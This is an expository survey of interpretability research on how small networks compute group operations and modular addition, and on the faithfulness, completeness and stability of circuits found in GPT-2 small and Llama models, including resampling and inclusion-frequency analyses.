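$$\rho(k) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

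Multiplying the matrices for 10 hours and 3 hours gives the matrix for 13 hours, which is the same as the matrix for 1 hour.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this for any group. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})\big)$. Here $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $z$ is the right answer, because the two matrices then multiply to give the identity.

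They gave four pieces of evidence. In their main network, the scores predicted by two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the real scores. One is a single number that records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other is a 4 × 4 matrix. The input tables used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, matching the 16 matrix entries plus the single number. The team also recovered $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden neurons. When they removed the part of it that belonged to the 4 × 4 representation, the network did worse than random guessing.

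One of their results looks more problematic in hindsight. In the neurons that handled the 4 × 4 representation, $\rho(xy)$ accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, while $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ accounted for 77 per cent. Ablations suggested that only the $\rho(xy)$ component mattered, but this left unclear how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found *cosets*, with no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Of the 120 permutations, 24 leave item 1 in place 1, and these form a smaller group. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives the 24 permutations that put item 1 in place 5, which form a coset of that group.

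A neuron can test whether $xy$ belongs to this coset without multiplying the permutations. One permutation moves item 1 to some place, and the other moves the item in some place to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places for one permutation and the opposite values for the other, so the two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. A positive sum therefore rules out the coset, and another neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative sums. Tests for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to identify the permutation.

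Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. The values of over 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. The team also predicted the effects of some unusual interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect mismatches in both directions, improved the networks. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted their account, because the trace rises with the number of cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share.

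### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team had left the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account allowed many sets of values that cancel in the right cases, including some that also nearly cancel in wrong cases, and it omitted the constant that the final layer adds to each score.

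The missing structure was a set of points. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a four-dimensional space, and that space contains five evenly spaced points that every one of these matrices merely shuffles. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these points, $p$ and $q$, and together the neurons compute

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{p,\,q} p^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, q \;\cdot\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^\top (p - q)\big]$$

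where $u$ is a fixed direction. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the permutation that changes nothing, so the matrix leaves $q$ where it is. The first factor is then largest when $p$ and $q$ are the same point, but in that case the second factor is zero. The largest penalties therefore disappear for the right answer. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some of the points, so large penalties can fall on pairs whose second factor is not zero.

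A neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they have both properties that the earlier teams reported. The new account also explains why networks in the original data learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. So passing those tests was weak evidence for the coset account, even though its predictions had looked quite specific.

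### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a network that places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, the rotation example above. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the *clock* algorithm and reported that similar networks often use another, the *pizza* algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 2 add up to 2, as do 11 and 3, and both midpoints lie on the line from 1 to 7. Every sum has its own line, so the midpoint usually determines the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

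The two algorithms predict different scores for an answer $z$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(x+y-z)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(x+y-z)\big)$$

Here $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention layer treated both inputs equally. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75 per cent might have seemed a decent result. A network with ordinary, learned attention seemed to use the clock.

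Two later studies disputed the division. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both algorithms as versions of one strategy, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the answer is the one number in all the cosets. Both teams used 59 as the modulus, which is prime and has no useful cosets. The network therefore uses *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together after a reordering of the circle. About $\log n$ different orderings are enough to single out the answer among $n$ numbers.

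They suggest that the same idea covers the permutation networks, but they did not test the many groups in between. It is also easier for a network to fit a description this abstract than a specific algorithm, so the description's success across architectures is weaker evidence of what any one network does.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded the trained clock network of Zhong and colleagues and found the pizza structure in it. For neurons that share a circle, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance in their inputs, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. Under assumptions that held well in hundreds of trained networks, the first layer can form only this disc or a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus, which no earlier study had listed, appeared in networks that receive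 the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

That conclusion may be too strong. The original clock and pizza networks still differed clearly in how their scores depended on the distance between the inputs, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on which differences one ignores.

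### When the list omits the truth

Suppose that, before the third account appeared, an analyst had given the matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks equal prior weight, and the evidence favoured the coset account by 19 to 1. The coset account would have had a posterior weight of 0.95. Now suppose the third account made the same data 1,000 times as probable as the coset account did. Adding it to the list, again with equal prior weights, would cut the coset account's weight to 0.001. The analyst could not have told from the original 0.95 that an account was missing, because the weights only compare the listed accounts with each other. More data would probably have raised the 0.95 further.

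The analyst can't fix this by adding "none of the above" to the list. That candidate assigns no probabilities to results, so it has no marginal likelihood, and its posterior weight would be a guess.

Averaging over more modest claims does help. Both properties of individual neurons, the one about representations and the one about cosets, held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined. An analyst who asked about each property separately, without treating the two algorithms as the only options, could have accepted both properties. But no average over the two accounts would have produced the five points.

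Statisticians call a candidate set *M-closed* if it contains the process that generated the data and *M-open* if it does not. Most theorems about model averaging assume the closed case, though Steel considers the open case more realistic in economics. The main objection to averaging in the open case is that it seems illogical to give prior probabilities to models known to be false. Steel prefers to read the prior as a belief about which models are "useful proxies" for the truth. He also quotes the statistician Edward George, who argued that a weighted mixture of models can come closer to the truth than any model on the list. For example, if one forecast is always two points too high and another always two points too low, their average is exactly right.

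This is a good defence of averaging for prediction, such as forecasting how a network will respond to an ablation. It is much weaker for questions about mechanism, because a mixture of 5 per cent matrix multiplication and 95 per cent cosets is not an algorithm a network could run.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

A better safeguard is a score that does not depend on the rival explanations. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced one in 2024, called *compact proofs*, which scores an explanation by how much it helps to prove about the network. Wu and colleagues write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns zero meets this requirement with almost no computation, and one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but takes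 longest. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy in much less time than trying every input. The running time also measures the length of the proof, since a record of the program's steps is itself a proof.

The program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer in that network, then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test. Under the five-point account, the lead is the same for every input, so the program needs to run the idealized network only once.

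| Method, applied to 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Five-point explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4 per cent average combines guarantees close to 100 per cent for about half the networks with guarantees of zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without a known departure, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They discovered this because the proofs failed, and model averaging would not have revealed it.

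But a guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation. The coset account, for example, scored zero even though it is partly right. Someone has to turn an informal account into a program, and the program must assume the worst case wherever the account is vague.

### Other explanations that would pass

A high guarantee shows that the explanation is accurate enough to account for the network's performance, but it doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well. Two idealized networks with different internal steps but the same scores would be equally close to the real network and could support equally good proofs.

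The circuits of Hadad and colleagues come with a different guarantee but have the same limitation. To check a circuit $C$ of a network $G$, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. Verification software then tries to prove that

$$\lVert f_C(v) - f_G(v) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $v$ within a small distance of the chosen examples, where $\delta$ is the largest difference they will accept. A successful proof covers every input in that range, but it says nothing about inputs further away, and it concerns only the circuit that the researchers submitted.

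Several circuits can therefore pass, as all 16 would in the toy XOR example. Even if someone proved that no smaller faithful circuit exists, there could still be others of the same size.

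## Indirect object identification in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has too many circuits to list, so researchers compare their methods on a few widely studied test cases. The most popular uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) named this task indirect object identification and presented a circuit for it that became the field's standard example.

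GPT-2 small does the task well, scoring the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts. Most studies measure its performance by the *logit difference*, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56.

### The 2022 circuit

A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues looked for this algorithm by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's signal only along chosen routes through the model. Three heads in the last few layers, the *name movers*, attend from the end of the sentence to the names and copy the one they attend to most. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the subject, relying on still earlier heads that detect a repeated name. The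 whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Conmy and colleagues later wrote it out as 1,041 edges.

Two classes of heads complicate this account. The *negative name movers*, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), lower the score of whichever name they attend to, so they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model to hedge its predictions. When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The team had expected the circuit to fail. They selected the eight of these other heads with the largest effect and named them *backup name movers*. They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may have made the model robust to losing heads.

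With everything else ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a high score of this kind is not enough. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and answers correctly if either one does. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half of the mechanism. They therefore proposed a test of *completeness*, which damages the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ in the same way and checks that they still behave alike. For every set of components $K$ inside the circuit,

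$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. In the example, removing $C_1$ from both leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still works through $C_2$. The published circuit passed this test when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some where the gap reached 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete by its discoverers' own test.

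### What later tests found

The 87 per cent figure depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at particular positions in the sentence, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices one at a time. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the circuit and the model can behave quite differently on many prompts even when the average score is good.

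Miller and colleagues also argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing signals with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting signals to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. Two circuits found with different ablations may therefore differ because they perform different tasks.

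*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies three strict statistical tests to the circuit. A perfect circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half. Removing it should leave nothing that tracks the model's performance on the task, and it should contain no unnecessary edges. The circuit failed all three tests, and deleting about 20 per cent of its edges had little effect. But it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. The 2022 circuit is therefore far from arbitrary, even though it is neither complete nor minimal.

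The circuit also seems to combine at least two mechanisms. Researchers write A for the right answer and B for the other name, so the sentence about Mary and John is ABBA, and it becomes BABA if it starts with "John and Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both but received very different signals. In BABA prompts, earlier heads marked the right name as the second item in a pair, while in ABBA prompts they supplied more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters followed the wording of the prompt instead.

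### A search that avoids earlier circuits

These studies tested or refined one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead set out to find as many different circuits for the task as possible. It builds on a search method called DiscoGP, which gives every edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$ and turns it into a score $\sigma(l_e)$ between 0 and 1 for keeping the edge. The method then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize

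$$L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{reuse}}$$

The first three terms favour circuits that give the right answers, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. The new term is the last one:

$$L_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all the model's edges, and $R$ is the set of edges that an earlier search selected. The penalty is $\lambda_s/|E|$ for an ordinary edge and $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$ for an edge in $R$. If we read the per-edge penalty as a prior, it is designed to disfavor edges that earlier searches found.

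The researchers kept only prompts that the full model answered correctly. They then ran each circuit with every other edge set to zero and counted how often it scored the right name above the wrong one. They call a subgraph that works under these conditions a "sheaf". In their first example, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges were both right on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself", overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent.

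The first pair of circuits shared twice as many edges as chance would give, so the paper's description of these overlaps as close to chance is not quite right for that pair. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of the model's 32,491, would share about 46. The penalty also accounts for much of the separation. Two searches without it, differing only in random seed, produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent, with about eleven times as many shared edges as chance would give. The pair whose edges overlapped by 4.1 per cent had a 64.2 per cent overlap in components (heads and MLP blocks), so the two circuits differed mainly in how those components were connected.

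"Perfect" is also a fairly weak standard, because a circuit meets it if it ranks the correct name above the other. The researchers ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When the goal was to reproduce the full model's predictions for every token, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 per cent. When the goal was only to get the name right, that overlap fell to 6.4 per cent. Many of the rival circuits may therefore match the model's choice of name but differ from it on nearly every other prediction.

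### Twenty circuits as inclusion frequencies

The researchers next ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy and 929 edges, or 2.9 per cent of the model's total. Of the 7,382 different edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 (0.15 per cent) appeared in all 20. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats this as evidence that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

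The ratio is a poor test of that idea because it can fall but never rise as runs accumulate. Each new circuit can only remove edges from the shared set or add edges to the total. A single circuit can therefore exclude an edge from the shared set even if all the others contain it, which is the same weakness that extreme bounds analysis has.

Inclusion frequencies give a different impression. The paper does not calculate how many edges random circuits would share, but its edge counts are enough to do so. If every circuit were a random selection of edges, the expected number common to all of them would be the number of edges in the model multiplied by the density of each circuit in turn:

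$$32{,}491 \times 0.029^{20} \approx 6 \times 10^{-27}$$

The table compares this baseline with the numbers the searches actually produced.

| Number of circuits | Edges shared by chance | Edges shared, searches without the penalty | Edges shared, searches with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 292 | 213 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 128 | 105 |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 64 | 41 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 20 | 11 |

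Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits (an inclusion frequency of 1.00). This is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even five random circuits would almost certainly have no edge common to all five. The overlap is more striking because the searches penalized reusing edges.

The 20 circuits together used 7,382 edges, whereas 20 random circuits of the same size would have used about 14,300. More than three quarters of the model's edges have an inclusion frequency of zero. The average edge in the combined set appeared in only 2.5 of the 20 circuits, and the last circuit still added 141 edges that none of the others had used. The data therefore suggest a small core of edges, a large group that varies from circuit to circuit, and a majority that none of the circuits used.

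With 20 independent runs, an edge that appears every time could still have a true frequency as low as 0.86, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This calculation applies to the searches without the penalty, since the penalty makes each run depend on earlier ones. Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat, because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some edges near the input may be necessary for processing almost any text. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the first MLP block was the only one whose removal on its own seriously hurt performance. A fairer comparison would check how many of the 11 edges also appear in every circuit for an unrelated task.

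### The three-edge circuit

With everything except the 11 shared edges set to zero, the model got more than 90 per cent of the prompts right. The researchers then searched smaller subsets and found a circuit of only three edges that scored 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, and then to the output.

This circuit is odd because head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers. A likely explanation is that the head attends to all positions equally. The three-edge circuit supplies only the head's values, which determine what it passes on. Its other inputs, the queries and keys that determine where it attends, are zero, so it can't distinguish one position from another. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower John's more.

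That would be a legitimate way to solve the task, but the intact model does not seem to use head 10.7 this way. Wang and colleagues found that in the intact model, the head attends mainly to the right name and reduces that name's lead. If the explanation is correct, an edge can appear in every circuit that works in isolation and still have the opposite effect in the full model.

The researchers also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

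| Edges removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that none of the edges is indispensable. This is true of each edge individually, but the same table shows that the model needs at least two of the three. The strongest claim is therefore about the group, as with substitute variables in a growth regression, and testing one edge at a time does not reveal it.

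The failures are hard to interpret, though. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so at 31 per cent the damaged model systematically favours the wrong one. Setting an edge to zero can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive, and Wang and colleagues had avoided this kind of ablation because it gave noisy results. It is also strange that the second removal matters so much, because the edges form a chain and cutting any one of them already blocks that route to the output. The rest of the damage must travel through other connections. The experiment is worth repeating with signals patched in from similar prompts.

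Zero ablation may also explain some of the variety among circuits. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When they patched in signals from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges found across the runs (29 per cent) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits were about six times as large, and the share fell to 4 per cent.

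### Does the core survive when the task is split?

On the full task, the three edges look essential as a group. Deleting them from the earlier circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and a search that excluded them from the start found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. But when the researchers searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, they found accurate circuits for each that used none of the three edges and less than 3.5 per cent of the model. They think the edges looked indispensable only because the task combined the two kinds of prompt.

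This fits the two clusters that Franco and colleagues found and is a good reason to report inclusion frequencies for each template separately. An edge with a frequency of 1.00 on the mixed prompts may be included because one circuit has to handle both orders.

However, splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. In ABBA prompts the right answer is always the first name, and in BABA prompts it is always the second. A circuit could get every ABBA prompt right by copying the first name, without detecting that the other name appears twice. The circuits without the core may therefore have solved a simpler problem than indirect object identification. Running each one on prompts with the other order would test this directly, because a circuit that relies only on position would choose the wrong name almost every time.

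The ban shows that a search can find a working circuit without the three edges, but unlike an inclusion frequency, it doesn't show how often an unrestricted search would leave them out. On present evidence, no single edge seems necessary for every working circuit. The stronger claim that the circuits have no common core conflicts with the paper's own counts, at least for the mixed task.

### One unknown circuit or several working ones

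Suppose half of all searches return circuit A and half return circuit B. The model might use only one of them, with the evidence too weak to identify which, or it might use both at the same time. The inclusion frequencies would be the same in either case.

Model averaging is meant for the first situation, in which only one candidate can be right, so its weights add up to 1. If both circuits are at work, "the model uses A" and "the model uses B" are both true, and each should have a probability near 1. More evidence would not help the analyst choose between them.

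Economists can handle several causes because their candidate set includes regressions with several variables. If schooling and trade both raise growth, an equation with both should fit better than one with either alone, so it will gain weight. The corresponding candidate here is the union of A and B. But if A and B already get every prompt right, their union cannot score higher, and any penalty on edges will count against it. For the pair with 4.1 per cent overlap, the union has 2,351 edges, about twice as many as either circuit. An average based on accuracy and size would therefore give it almost no weight, even if the model used both. The analyst needs a different kind of evidence, not more candidates. The completeness test, for example, compares how the circuit and the model respond to damage.

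Damaging the model can distinguish the two situations, as with edges a and b in the introductory example. If A and B work in parallel and either is enough, the model should still do the task when it loses one and fail only when it loses both.

The results for the actual pair do not match that pattern. Removing either circuit from the full model cut its accuracy to about 46 per cent, although most of the other circuit was still in place. The shared edges are the likely reason. If both circuits contain the three-edge core, as all 20 circuits in the later series do, removing either one also removes the core, which alone is enough to break the model. This would also make the search's completeness requirement easy to satisfy, because any circuit that includes the core would pass. A sharper test would remove only the edges unique to A, then only those unique to B. If accuracy held after each removal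 but collapsed when both sets were removed together, the case for parallel circuits would be much stronger.

Until someone does this, the evidence fits a shared bottleneck with many interchangeable parts around it at least as well as it fits separate mechanisms. Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation, as Makou and colleagues argue from experiments on other tasks. Some of the variation is noise, since resampling the task's prompts also changes which edges a search selects.

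### Coexisting circuits and backups

Backup components are a third possibility. The backup name movers normally supply the answer only when the main name movers fail. McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2023 and named it the *hydra effect*. When they removed an important attention head or layer, another component compensated.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its circuits are different because they are all active when the model runs normally. Its main test can't establish this, because it runs each circuit in isolation by setting about 97 per cent of the model's edges to zero, which does much more damage than removing three heads. A circuit made entirely of backups could pass, because the test switches off the components that the backups normally stand in for.

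To distinguish backups from coexisting circuits, researchers have to measure a component's contribution before ablating anything else. Wang and colleagues did this with path patching and found that the name movers had a large direct effect on the output in the intact model, while the backups became important only after they ablated the name movers. The distinction is not sharp, though, because four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers before the ablation and may have been doing a little of the same work all along. Researchers could find out whether circuits A and B both contribute by patching the edges found only in A, and then those found only in B, while the rest of the model runs normally.

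Anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs to know whether the model relies on one circuit or on several in parallel. If researchers are only unsure which single circuit it uses, they can find where to intervene by gathering better evidence. But disabling the best-supported of several parallel circuits will leave the behaviour in place. Backups are the hardest case, because a component that contributes almost nothing in the intact model can restore the behaviour after the intervention.

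## Repeating circuit discovery on resampled prompts

Apart from backups and parallel mechanisms, circuits can differ simply because researchers score each edge on a limited sample of prompts. In a 2026 study of circuit discovery as estimation, Méloux and colleagues measured this effect by running the same search many times on slightly different sets of prompts.

### Scoring edges with gradients

They mainly tested attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates an edge's importance from a gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the version for edges, EAP, and found that its scores correlated only weakly with exact patching in a small model ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so even rough scores can be useful.

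One source of error is a flat gradient. Suppose performance rises with the signal on an edge until the signal reaches 1, then levels off. If the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers performance by 1. But the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so EAP scores the edge as zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted input $x'$ to the clean input $x$:

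$$s_e(x) \approx \left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

The EAP-IG experiments use five points. If the signal in the example grows evenly, the gradients at those points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

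### How noisy scores produce different circuits

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. (Dividing by the mean makes unimportant edges look especially volatile, because their means are close to zero.)

Averaging over $N$ prompts divides this spread by $\sqrt{N}$. The table shows how often an edge would enter the circuit under a rule that keeps every edge with an average score above 0.010.

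| True average score | Standard deviation across prompts | Selected with 100 prompts | Selected with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | Half the mean | 97% | 100% |
| 0.011 | Equal to the mean | 82% | 100% |
| 0.009 | Half the mean | 1% | 0% |
| 0.009 | Equal to the mean | 13% | 0% |

A thousand prompts are enough for these two edges, but a model with tens of thousands of edges may have many closer to the cut-off. The search can also amplify small changes. A common greedy method starts at the output and adds only edges that lead into components already in the circuit, so if one edge near the output drops out, every edge that reached the output only through it drops out too.

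### What happened under resampling

To see how much circuits change in practice, Méloux and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a single data set. It draws $N$ prompts at random with replacement from the original $N$, so some appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear. They drew 100 resamples and ran the full search on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new prompts from the same generator.

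The three tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), the date task (greater-than) and subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are". The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
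| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

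Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share 72 per cent of their edges. At 0.34, they share about half.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table passes, and its circuit has a single edge. That result also depends on the scoring method. For the same task, a variant of EAP-IG that averages over the model's internal activations instead of its inputs returned a 21-edge circuit that didn't include the original edge and matched the model about as well. The threshold is useful as a warning, but a researcher could meet it by making the circuit very small.

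The gap between the bootstrap and new prompts is puzzling because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new data set of the same size, so the two should give similar overlaps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompt distribution than individual edges are to sampling noise. But the circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for the circuits from new prompts, so the experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the number of prompts. Instability is also weaker evidence against circuit discovery when the circuits disagree with the model this often than when they reproduce its behaviour.

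Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama Instruct, two greater-than circuits with 28 and 10 edges had only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086, although each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts. For IOI, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge.

Other search methods have similar problems. With ACDC, Makou and colleagues found that 27 to 79 per cent of edges appeared in only one or two of three runs under the same conditions. They recommend keeping only edges that appear in at least two of the three runs.

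### Better scores and different wordings

Better scoring can remove some of this noise. EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as if the signal on an edge moved evenly between the corrupted and clean prompts. In the example of the flat gradient, suppose the signal instead stays below 1 for four of the five points and then jumps to 2. EAP-IG would score the edge at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, although the true effect is still 1.

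Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step. They tested it on four models and three tasks, comparing circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and were about as faithful.

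But CEAP does not remove the differences between wordings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over templates can hide this, which may be why paraphrased data sets had overlaps of around 0.8 in the earlier study. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can word the task in endless ways. That goes further than their evidence, because many templates could share a few circuits.

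### From resampled circuits to inclusion frequencies

Researchers can find which edges are stable by counting how many of the resampled circuits contain each edge, which gives its inclusion frequency. The average overlap does not identify the stable edges.

Méloux and colleagues reported how often edges appeared across 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, although they varied the settings as well as the prompts. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 were in at least 30 per cent of the circuits, and about 44 were in at least half. Four edges in their list of the most common ones have a frequency above 0.80, though they give the number as seven in the accompanying text.

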